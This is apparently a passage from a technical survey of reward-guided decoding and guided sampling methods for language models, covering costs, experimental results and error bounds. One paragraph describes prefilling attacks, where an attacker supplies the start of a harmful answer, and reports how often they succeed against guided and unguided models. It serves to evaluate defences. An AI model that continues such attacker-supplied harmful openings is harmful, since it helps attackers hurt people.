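These formulas cover only the guided model. The reward model can waste even more computation, especially if it scores every token. The following table shows how many tokens it processes for one 128-token answer to a 100-token prompt.

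| Method | Reward evaluations | Tokens read without a cache | Tokens read with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 1,824 | 1,124 |
| ARGS, k = 10 | 1,280 | 210,560 | 1,380 |

With a cache, the reward model processes only slightly more text in ARGS than in Best-of-8. Much of the computation in token-level search is therefore avoidable reprocessing, although the models must still alternate 128 times.

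A cache only works for a reward model that processes text from left to right, as the guided model does. DeBERTa, one of the models that Quamar and colleagues use for scoring, processes text in both directions. Each new token can change DeBERTa's representations of all the earlier tokens, so it has to process the whole text again each time. It has only 0.3 billion parameters, which keeps the extra computation tolerable.

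### Why partial answers are hard to score

A typical reward model is trained only on finished text. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model can assign any value to a partial answer and still fit its training data perfectly. In their extreme example, the model gives every prefix a score of zero and gives the correct reward only at the last token. A search that uses this model follows the unguided probabilities until the final token, when the rest of the text is already fixed.

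The theorem shows that there is no guarantee, but the scores may still be useful in practice because neural networks usually generalize to some extent to text they were not trained on. On 50 prompts, Quamar and colleagues found that the correlation between DeBERTa's scores for partial answers and its final scores was 0.51 after the first block of 32 tokens and 0.97 after the third. This is encouraging for block search, but less so for ARGS, which has to rank prefixes that differ in a single token.

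One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues assume that if people preferred one answer to another, each prefix of the preferred answer is also better than the prefix of the same length from the other answer. A prefix's score then reflects how often answers that begin with it won their comparisons.

A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* how their own remedy can fail. For example, people might prefer answer A to B, and B to both C and D, where A, C and D begin the same way. B's opening then wins two of its three comparisons with the shared opening, so it gets the higher score even though the shared opening leads to the best answer.

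Controlled Decoding, a method from 2024, instead trains a value function to predict the average reward of the guided model's completions. Rashid and colleagues also object to using the average. In their example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the search avoids the opening that can lead to the best answer. They propose scoring each prefix by its best possible completion, which gives 6 and 4.

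Which score is right depends on what happens next. If the guided model finishes the answer alone, the average is the sensible choice, since the first opening goes badly half the time. The maximum assumes that later steps will find the best continuation, and it can overrate an opening whose only good completion is one the model would almost never write. The tilted distribution requires something in between:

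V(prefix) = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the model's completions )

At β = 1, this gives the first opening a value of 5.31, compared with 4 for the second. At β = 6, the first opening's value falls to 2.60. The risky opening is therefore better under strong guidance (β = 1) and the safe one under weak guidance (β = 6), so a value function trained for one strength is not exactly right for another.

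### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

The 2025 paper also reduces the number of reward evaluations. Its reward model, FaRMA, has the output layer of a language model and scores every possible next token in a single pass. A 128-token answer then needs 128 passes of each model, whatever the value of k.

Training alternates between two objectives. The first is the usual comparison of finished answers. The second requires the score of a prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. If this holds at every position, the first token of the best finished answer has the same score as the whole answer. An ordinary reward model would need a separate pass for each token in the vocabulary to find the highest score, which would make the second objective impractical.

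Rashid and colleagues tested the methods on summaries that a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote of Reddit posts, using A40 and A100 GPUs. They compared the methods with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which fine-tunes the model on preference pairs.

| Method | Model passes per summary | Reward evaluations per summary | Minutes for the test | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
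| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO | – | – | 2 | 2.08 |

The test covered 100 summaries, and the averages have standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18, so FaRMA's advantage in speed is much clearer than its advantage in reward. On a dialogue task with a larger model, CARDS had a higher average reward than FaRMA (1.92 against 1.80) but took 20 minutes instead of 5.

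How long CARDS takes depends heavily on its threshold. Raising the threshold from 2.08 to 8.5 on the summaries increased the reward from 1.73 to 2.60 and the time from 17 to 78 minutes. In the dialogue test, raising it from 4.25 to 8.5 increased the time from 50 to 110 minutes without any gain in reward. CARDS also tended to give nearly the same answer to a dialogue prompt each time. The average overlap between repeated answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the unguided model and 0.24 for FaRMA.

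On the summarization task, FaRMA did not save computation compared with DPO. Training FaRMA took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes. DPO took 150 minutes on one, because it trained only a small set of added weights. The DPO-tuned model then ran at full speed and earned about the same reward. FaRMA does keep the flexibility of guidance, and an operator can reuse it with another model that has the same vocabulary.

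### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Another way to save work is to leave most tokens alone. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, propose a method called Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), which consults a value model only where the guided model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = − Σ p(token) log p(token)

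Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The three tokens with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, while three equally likely tokens have 1.10. Where the entropy exceeds a threshold, SIA scores the ten most probable tokens and adjusts their probabilities, much as ARGS does. Elsewhere, the guided model chooses the token as usual. This gate costs almost nothing, since the model has computed the probabilities anyway. (Similar gates can decide when to apply a steering vector.)

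Hu and colleagues compared entropy with other gates: choosing tokens at random, steering only the first tokens, and using how far back the model's attention reaches. Entropy gave the best results overall. Steering the first tokens worked about as well on harmful requests when the share of steered tokens was small, but worse on ordinary instructions. The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks, which should make tuning easier.

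#### The value model

SIA leaves the guided model unchanged but requires training a value model, usually of the same size. The training data are about 117,000 prompts with answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores each finished answer. Training takes a few hours on one H200 GPU.

Earlier methods trained the value at every position to equal the final reward. Hu and colleagues found that the values then become almost uniform after the first few tokens, so they barely help in choosing between tokens. Their own loss requires only the average of the values over all positions to equal the reward:

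loss = ( average of V(prefix) over the answer − reward )²

This allows the values to differ from token to token. But many patterns of values have the same average, so the loss alone doesn't ensure that high values go to good tokens. Evidence that they do has to come from tests. Rashid and colleagues identified a similar problem with ordinary reward models.

One such test inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through answers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on chat data, the inserted tokens' values were 4.80 standard deviations below those of the other tokens with the new loss, compared with 1.28 with the older loss. The older loss detected the phrase better at the very start of an answer. The new values seem to respond to bad text wherever it appears, but detecting nonsense is easier than choosing between two plausible words.

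#### When ARGS makes answers worse

Before applying the gate, Hu and colleagues steered every token and compared several sources of scores. The table gives the average reward from a separate reward model on 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval.

| Model and test | No guidance | ARGS | Value model, older loss | Value model, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
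| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS helped a little on harmful requests but lowered Qwen3's reward on ordinary instructions from 1.81 to −9.57, so leaving the model unguided would have been better.

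ARGS did better in other tests. It raised the reward for Reddit summaries in the comparison above. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 44.1% to 51.4%. That experiment used an instruction-trained model and a larger reward model, whereas Hu and colleagues steered base models, which lack instruction training.

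The scale of the reward may also have contributed to the failure. Hu and colleagues kept the weight at 1, although average rewards in their test range over more than 30 points. At that weight, a gap of 5 points between two prefixes can easily override the guided model's token probabilities, which favor fluent text. A smaller weight might have prevented some of the damage, so the result is evidence against ARGS with an untuned weight and a reward model for finished answers.

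#### Sparse against dense steering

With the new value model, performance usually peaked when SIA steered between 20% and 80% of the tokens. The next table shows AlpacaEval rewards, with scores out of ten from GPT-4o in brackets. The last column covers the developer's instruction-trained version of each model.

| Model | Unguided | Every token | Uncertain tokens | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
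| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.55 (6.66) | 4.16 (6.89) | 6.20 (6.97) | 4.20 (6.95) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.39 (7.17) | 9.70 (7.18) | 11.07 (7.69) | 10.06 (7.62) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −12.50 (3.99) | 1.54 (6.09) | 1.37 (6.25) | 11.06 (7.37) |

Steering fewer tokens was at least as good as steering every token by GPT-4o's scores, though the difference was tiny for the smaller Qwen3. On harmful requests, steering every token earned slightly more reward in all three cases. Sparse steering therefore mainly saves computation, with little or no loss of quality. A plausible reason for the occasional gain is that every intervention adds some error from the value model, and these errors can accumulate over an answer.

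Coverage also limits the Llama result. The base model often repeats itself or copies the prompt, and searching over its ten most probable tokens can't make it as fluent as further training does.

#### How much SIA saves

Hu and colleagues find that steering about 20% of tokens matches Best-of-8, and they estimate that it uses roughly four times less computation. For a 128-token answer, steering this share of tokens takes about 256 value evaluations. They count these as twice the computation of ordinary decoding but seem to omit the guided model's own 128 passes. With those included, SIA uses three times as much computation as ordinary decoding and Best-of-8 about eight times as much, so the reduction is closer to 2.7 times. A smaller value model would increase the reduction, and in further tests a 4-billion-parameter value model successfully guided models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

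SIA can also be combined with Best-of-N. If each candidate is better, fewer candidates are enough, and the combination matched the quality of plain Best-of-N with 3 to 6 times fewer forward passes. The measurements below are for 100 prompts on one H200 GPU, at matched quality.

| Model | Best-of-N | Best-of-N with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.52 s, 4.16 GB | 10.65 s, 8.91 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.36 s, 8.64 GB | 9.06 s, 19.73 GB |
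| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.48 s, 7.03 GB | 2.73 s, 14.57 GB |

Memory use roughly doubles because the value model also has to be loaded. The speed-ups, from 5.5 to 18.9 times, might be smaller on a busy server. The test used a batch size of one, which suggests that Best-of-N generated its candidates one after another. Generating them in parallel would reduce the speed-ups.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of a token's importance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens the model is uncertain about make no difference to quality or safety, while some it predicts confidently have large effects. If a model confidently starts to comply with a dangerous request, the gate stays closed even though those tokens affect safety.

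### Spending more on the opening

AdaSearch, a method by Quamar and colleagues, allocates computation by position in the answer. It writes an answer in four blocks. For each block, it generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score before starting the next. A uniform schedule tries 30 candidates per block. The "decay" schedule tries 64, 32, 16 and 8, and the "growth" schedule reverses this order. With blocks of 32 tokens, each schedule generates 3,840 tokens, as many as Best-of-30 with 128-token answers.

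The argument for focusing on the early blocks is that the opening constrains the rest of the answer. Reward variance among candidates also fell by nearly half from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth, so there was less to gain from choosing carefully late in the answer.

GPT-4.1 compared the results with unguided answers. The win rates below are averages over the study's eight models. Those in the decay and growth rows are also averages over three versions of each schedule.

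| Method | Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 70.5% | 55.1% |
| AdaSearch, growth | 72.5% | 57.6% |
| AdaSearch, uniform | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| AdaSearch, decay | 76.9% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from searching in blocks. The uniform schedule beats Best-of-30 by 5 to 8 points, and shifting effort to the opening adds less than 2 points. On GSM8K with the older model Pythia, however, Best-of-30 beats both the uniform and the average decay schedule.

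AdaBeam applies the same schedules to beam width. On harmlessness with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the decay schedule won 82.2% of comparisons, compared with 78.5% for uniform and 75.3% for growth.

Methods that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. AdaSearch needs 120 reward evaluations where Best-of-30 needs 30, and it has to stop after each block to compare the candidates. Its first block also requires 64 parallel sequences, although they are short. But no single candidate can delay the others for more than one block.

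Hu and colleagues' entropy gate mostly selected early tokens on harmful requests, but on ordinary instructions it selected tokens throughout the answer. A fixed, front-loaded schedule therefore seems reasonable for refusals. For long answers with important decisions near the end, such as the final lines of a program, a gate that responds to the text is probably safer.

### Using the gradient of the reward

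All the methods above choose among continuations that the guided model itself proposes. Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO) tries to escape this limit. It also waits for a token with high entropy, but then asks which token would raise the reward most, whether or not the guided model considers it likely:

1. The program runs the reward model on the current text and computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the choice of token at the uncertain position. This estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary at once.
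2. It inserts the most promising one, called a nudging token.
3. The guided model continues from there until its next uncertain position, which completes a segment.
4. The program repeats this up to a set number of times, using the latest segment to compute a new gradient, and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

Computing the gradient requires access to the reward model's internals and a backward pass, which takes more computation than scoring alone. The gradient is also only a local estimate, and an inserted token may not fit the sentence. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports that sampling nudging tokens according to their gradient scores made decoding unstable, so GGRO always picks the highest-scoring token. An earlier method, SEA, applies reward gradients to the logits throughout the answer. In the same tests, SEA lowered the average helpfulness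 score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 8.03 to 7.34 out of ten, often because the text became incoherent.

GGRO seems most useful when good continuations are rare. One experiment used prefilling attacks, in which an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from them. These attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against the unguided Llama model, 43.1% with ARGS and 34.3% with Best-of-64. The paper describes GGRO's gains as especially large under such attacks. In one example, GGRO turned the answer into a refusal, which none of 64 independent samples had done. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model. This is to be expected, since the gradient can only point towards what the reward model prefers, whether or not that preference is correct.

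## Error build-up and the limits of guided sampling

The searches in the previous section favour text that scores well, but they don't guarantee any particular distribution of answers. A stricter aim is to sample from the tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. A program could do this easily if it knew the exact value of every partial answer. In practice it has only estimates, and their errors can build up over a long answer.

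### What exact values would make possible

Let v(prefix) be the average of exp(r/β) over the guided model's completions, so that the value V in the previous section is β log v. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain that a program that knows v can sample exactly, one token at a time, by choosing each token with probability

p(token | prefix) · v(prefix + token) / v(prefix)

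These probabilities add up to one because v(prefix) is the average of v over the possible next tokens. Multiplying them over a whole answer cancels every v except the first and the last. This leaves p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the v of the empty prefix, which is exactly the tilted distribution.

The same formula works for a pass-or-fail check if exp(r/β) is replaced by a score of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for answers that fail. Then v is the probability that a completion passes, and the target is the model's own output distribution restricted to passing answers.

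Without values, the program has to generate complete answers and accept or reject each one. The cost depends on sequence-level coverage, the highest ratio of target to original probability for any complete answer. With exact values, it depends on token-level coverage, the highest such ratio for any single next token. (The coverage coefficient in the section on Best-of-N averages the ratio instead of taking its maximum.)

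Suppose that at each of H steps, the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, only one of which is right. Token-level coverage is 2, but sequence-level coverage is 2^H. For 100 steps, the program would need about 10^30 complete attempts without values, but only about 200 single-token attempts with them.

However, v averages over exponentially many completions. If the answer must satisfy a logic formula and the model picks every symbol at random, v of the empty prefix is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for computing this in general. Developers therefore usually train a value function to estimate v from sampled completions. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) points out that models that score partial answers are expensive to train and often become overconfident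 on long texts that differ from their training data.

### How small errors build up

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, in which an answer passes if it contains no c. The tokens a and b therefore each have probability 0.5 under the target distribution. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last token is a, and otherwise exact, the program picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524.

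Over 100 steps, the biased sampler produces 52.4 a's on average and the exact sampler produces 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone who saw one answer could guess which sampler produced it with only 59% accuracy. Over 10,000 steps, the averages are 5,238 and 5,000, the standard deviation is 50, and the guess would be right 99% of the time. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, rises from 0.19 to 0.98. It grows roughly as the error per step times √H, where H is the number of steps, until it approaches its maximum of 1.

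Every answer in this example still passes, and the error changes only how often each one appears. It therefore doesn't harm an operator who needs just one acceptable answer.

In a second example, guidance has no effect. The model chooses between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/H. The tilted distribution picks 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose the value estimate lags by one step, so the program uses the value of the prefix without its newest token. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it is the same for both candidate tokens. The program therefore keeps choosing them with equal probability, and the average reward stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.73.

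Errors do not build up in this way if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's estimated value equals the average of the estimates one token later. Consistent estimates are the exact values for a slightly different reward. Training a network by ordinary regression does not ensure this consistency.

### Backtracking

The late estimate still contains useful information, because it shows whether the previous token was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues use such information in VGB, a sampler that can delete tokens as well as add them. With v̂ as the estimated value, one step works as follows:

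1. With probability 1/2, leave the text unchanged. (The convergence proof needs this pause.)
2. Otherwise, give the option of deleting the last token a weight of v̂(prefix).
3. Give each possible next token a weight of p(token | prefix) · v̂(prefix + token).
4. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

In the example with the late estimate, whenever VGB moves from a partial answer, it deletes a final 0 with probability 0.65 and a final 1 with probability 0.41. It therefore tends to remove bad tokens one step after adding them.

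In the long run, the walk adds and deletes any given token equally often, at a rate proportional to p · v̂ for the text that includes the token. A complete answer y connects only to the text one token shorter, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(y) · v̂(y). If the program uses the true score for complete answers, the walk's visits to them follow the tilted distribution exactly. Errors in the values of partial answers then affect only how long the walk takes to approach that distribution.

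VGB is slow even with perfect values, because the weight for deleting then equals the total weight for adding, and the text is as likely to shrink as to grow. Such a random walk takes on the order of H² steps to travel a distance of H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about H² steps are also enough with imperfect values, if every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and the final scores are exact. But the walk may stop on an unfinished answer. The chance that it ends on a complete answer is at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), where 1 + ε is the largest error factor, so the program may have to run it about H times. That raises the total to about H³ steps, but a known modification that makes the walk stay longer at complete answers reduces it to about H².

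A trained network may be badly wrong on a few prefixes, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse errors that are small only on average over prefixes of target answers. The guarantee is then much weaker. For H = 100, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 10%, VGB could satisfy it while producing a typical target answer about 58,000 times less often than the target distribution would. They also show that bounding several more familiar error measures, including the absolute error of v̂, is not sufficient for any efficient sampler, so low training loss doesn't ensure even this weaker guarantee.

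#### Experiments with VGB

The experiments mostly used short texts and small models. In one, a small language model completed strings of 32 brackets from an unusual opening. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with block-level Best-of-N and block-level rejection, allowing up to 32 candidates per block to keep the number of model queries about equal. No setting of the other methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the variety of correct answers.

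In another experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote test cases for a Python function. Across 1,000 correct outputs per run, the error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with ordinary token-level sampling. The two methods were about equal in the mix of data types and the share of distinct outputs.

In another test, the model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The usual method blocks every token that contains the letter, which can leave the model in the middle of a phrase it can't finish well. VGB can go back and choose a different phrase. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than the usual method's over a wide range of settings, although VGB used no trained value function.

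Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these gains require extra computation. To save time, their program stops at the first complete answer, a shortcut the proof doesn't cover. These results support backtracking as a way to reduce bias, but they don't show that it is worth the extra computation for answers of thousands of tokens.

### Sampling with a population of partial answers

VGB has to take its steps one after another. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also called particle filtering, instead develops N partial answers, or particles, in parallel:

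1. Extend each particle by one token or block, using the guided model.
2. Give each particle a weight of v̂(new prefix) / v̂(old prefix).
3. Draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising particles tend to appear several times, and weak ones tend to disappear.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete, then draw one according to the final weights.

If four particles have weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first has a 50% chance of filling each new place, so it gets two copies on average. Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring candidates, but the random draw gives weaker ones a chance in proportion to their estimated value.

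Redrawing too often can leave every particle with the same early text. Many programs therefore keep the weights and redraw only when the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights, falls below a threshold. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) and *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) both describe this procedure. The four particles above have an effective sample size of 2.9, so a program with a threshold of 2 would not redraw yet.

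Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target. With constants dropped, the bound is

distance ≲ √( H² · C · (D + 1) / N )

C is the token-level coverage. D measures the chi-square divergence between the prefix distributions that the true and estimated values produce, so rare errors matter less than in VGB's main guarantee. For H = 100, C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires about four million particles. The formula is no help in choosing N, but it is useful for showing that coverage and value error are the main influences on how many particles are needed. SMC's advantage over VGB is a shorter delay, since it needs only about H rounds if all the particles fit in memory.

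Even with perfect values, SMC needs at least on the order of √H particles, while token-by-token sampling needs only one. SMC needs more because the redraw makes each particle's survival depend on the others. Golowich and colleagues avoid this dependence by accepting or rejecting each extension independently until N are accepted. They also prove that if the values are wrong by a constant factor, no method that chooses particles without looking ahead can work with a fixed number of them as H grows. Their lower bound is log H / (4 log log H), which is about one particle for H = 10,000, so it matters little in practice.

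#### Does value error predict accuracy?

Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task with known exact values. They gave Qwen3-0.6B one prompt and set the target as the text it would write for a different prompt, so v is a ratio of two computable probabilities. With 32 particles and texts of 32 or 64 tokens, the sampling error rose with poorer coverage and less accurate values, as the theory predicts. SMC also came closer to the target than Best-of-N at every size they tested.

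Golowich and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a much smaller Qwen2.5 model. They ran SMC and Best-of-N 100 times on each problem in MATH-500, with N = 32. SMC was at least as accurate as Best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average doesn't come from a few large gains.

But on the ten problems they examined more closely, a larger measured value error often came with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also lose some kinds of correct solution. This increases the distance from the target distribution without harming a user who needs only one correct answer, so the distance is a poor measure of success on such tasks. It is more relevant when users need varied answers or when β is set to limit how far the output may move.

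### How much computation is unavoidable

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, prove that the roughly quadratic number of value queries is close to the best possible in the worst case. If the values of partial answers are accurate only to within a constant factor, some target distributions require about H²/log² H queries, even when the scores of complete answers are exact. If the partial-answer values are also exact, H queries are enough. The limit no longer applies if the target belongs to a known and sufficiently small family of distributions. They present this as a model of test-time training, which changes the language model's weights while it is in use, so the guided model is no longer fixed.

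The amount of computation can also grow exponentially. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure how inconsistent the estimates are from one step to the next using the Bellman error ε, the smallest number for which every v̂(prefix) is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average v̂ one step later. They prove that the worst-case number of operations grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2H/3). The table gives this expression without its unknown constant.

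| Steps | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 575 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^27 | 760 | 1.9 |

To avoid exponential growth in the worst case, the error must shrink roughly as 1/H, where H is the number of steps. If we assume only that v̂ changes by at most a factor of L per step, the bound is L^(2H/3), or about 10^20 for L = 2 and H = 100.

The proof assumes that the sampler can only draw next steps from the guided model and look up estimated values. The sampler must also have generated every part of the answer it returns, and its output distribution must be within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target on every input that satisfies the error bound. A sampler that works on most inputs but fails on a few contrived ones does not contradict the theorem.

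These results are compatible with VGB's guarantee because the conditions differ. VGB's main guarantee assumes a limit on the total error of each value, while the Bellman error is measured per step. If every step adds a 10% error in the same direction, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 14,000, after 100 steps, which VGB's condition excludes. If the Bellman error is 1/H, where H is the number of steps, the total factor cannot exceed about 2.7, so VGB's condition holds automatically.

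When the Bellman error is about 1/H, Zhu and Lu show that SMC needs on the order of L⁶H²/δ operations to come within a distance δ of the target. They also propose a method that generates guided answers one at a time and randomly decides whether each replaces the current one. The acceptance rule, a Metropolis–Hastings correction, uses the recorded scores to cancel the bias of the guidance. The number of operations this method needs grows as L · H³ but only logarithmically as δ shrinks, so it suits cases where the output must match the target very closely.

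#### Ordinary errors and worst cases

Real errors may do much less harm than these bounds suggest. In the example where the estimate is 10% too high after an "a", the Bellman error is about 5%. For plain token-by-token guidance, Zhu and Lu bound the distance from the target by 2Hε. Over 100 steps this bound is 10, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. The actual distance is 0.19.

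Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, show how much the pattern of errors matters when a program searches for one good answer and can return to any earlier partial answer. If each of n steps has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, the search takes about 2^n independent attempts, but only 2n steps on average if the program returns to the last good point. When n is 20, that is about a million attempts compared with 40 steps.

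The search program needs to estimate how much work remains from each point. If an adversary can choose the errors in these estimates, the search can take exponential time, even when each error is limited to a small percentage. If the errors are random and independent each time, the program can average several evaluations, and the running time stays polynomial. A trained reward model probably falls between these cases. It usually makes the same error each time it scores the same text, so averaging doesn't help, but nobody has chosen its errors to mislead the search.

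On 100 arithmetic puzzles with GPT-4, a version of this search solved 81%, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that explores solutions level by level. The search used 15,300 tokens per puzzle, while Tree of Thoughts used 19,200. Azarmehr and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeded, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt.

The number of steps also depends on how the program divides the answer. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 steps if the program scores every token, but ten if it scores blocks of 100. With ten steps and ε = 10%, Zhu and Lu's expression is 1.9. But good blocks may be much rarer than good tokens. If each token in a block of ten has a coverage of 2, the block's coverage can be as high as 1,024. Larger blocks therefore reduce the build-up of errors but require more candidates per step.

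### Estimating the value by sampling

A program can also estimate v without a trained value function, by completing each partial answer several times and averaging the results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, do this at a few points in each answer. Their method, Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling, works as follows:

1. The guided model writes M candidate continuations up to the next guidance point.
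2. It completes each candidate K times.
3. The program averages exp(r/β) over the K completions of each candidate.
4. It picks a candidate with probability proportional to this average and continues from there.

With a single guidance point and β close to zero, this method becomes Best-of-N. Li and colleagues recommend four or eight guidance points and K = 3. With M = 8, K = 3 and four points, the model generates up to 96 completions for one answer, although many are short and they can run in parallel.

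The reward also requires no training. The program collects the final answers from the completions and assigns a reward of 1 to those that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest. This suits tasks with a short final answer, but it can reinforce a mistake that the model makes often.

The table below gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaged over two maths tests, one science test and one programming test. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

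| Method | Average accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 60.6% | 1 |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 2.0 |
| Best-of-N | 66.3% | 5.2 |
| ETS | 69.3% | 7.4 |
| ETS with a small model | 66.5% | 5.3 |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 1 |

ETS beats both Best-of-N and the fine-tuned model, but it takes more than seven times as long per answer as the fine-tuned model. The figures are the best accuracies Li and colleagues found within a time limit, so they may overstate how well all the guided methods perform. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, ETS raised average accuracy from 44.0% to 54.8%, but accuracy on the science test stayed at 29.8%.

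The faster version uses a smaller model for the completions and weights each one by the ratio of the two models' probabilities to correct for the difference. On the larger Qwen3, it has almost the same accuracy and time as Best-of-N. The correction works poorly if the small model rarely writes what the large one would. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) reduces that risk in a related method by drawing candidate steps from several small models, so only one of them has to be able to produce a given step.

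Li and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the number of guidance points, but accuracy in their tests rose as they added points. They note that the bound assumes the same error at every point, which may not hold in practice. The average of three completions, each scored 0 or 1, can take only four values, so each estimate is very rough. The accuracy gains suggest that even rough estimates can guide a model well on problems with a checkable answer, but they do not show that the output is close to the tilted distribution.

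## Guiding one model with another model's predictions

Sampling from the tilted distribution requires value estimates for partial answers, and these estimates are hard to get right. A second language model can replace them because it already scores every possible next token. If developers have tuned a small model to follow instructions, a program can apply the effect of that tuning to a larger model without tuning the larger model itself.

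### Logit arithmetic

The usual method needs two versions of a small guide model, one from before tuning and one from after. All three models process the same text, and the program combines their logits for the next token:

guided logits = large model + α · (tuned guide − untuned guide)

The strength α is usually 1. The table below works through one step with a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
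|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned guide's logits | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Untuned guide's logits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference between the guides | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Guided logits, α = 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Probability before guidance | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability after guidance | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

With α = 0.5 the first two tokens are equally likely, at 0.46 each. With α = 2 the second token's probability rises to 0.94.

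Subtracting the untuned guide's logits cancels what the small model predicted before tuning. Both guides give token 3 a logit of 0.5, so its guided logit stays at 0, even if 0.5 was a poor estimate. Adding the tuned guide's logits without this subtraction would also add errors caused by the small model's gaps in knowledge.

The program multiplies each token's original probability by (tuned probability / untuned probability)^α and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is a tilt that uses the logarithm of the ratio as the reward.

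### From DExperts to proxy tuning

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used this formula to make GPT-2 less toxic. They tuned one guide on harmless comments and another on toxic ones, and set α to 2. Before applying the formula, the program removed tokens to which GPT-2 gave a low probability, so the guides could not bring them back.

Without guidance, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 52% of prompts, compared with 13% with guidance. Generating text directly from the harmless guide only reduced this to 46%, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the guides. Guidance also made the text less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts it, rose from 25 to 32.

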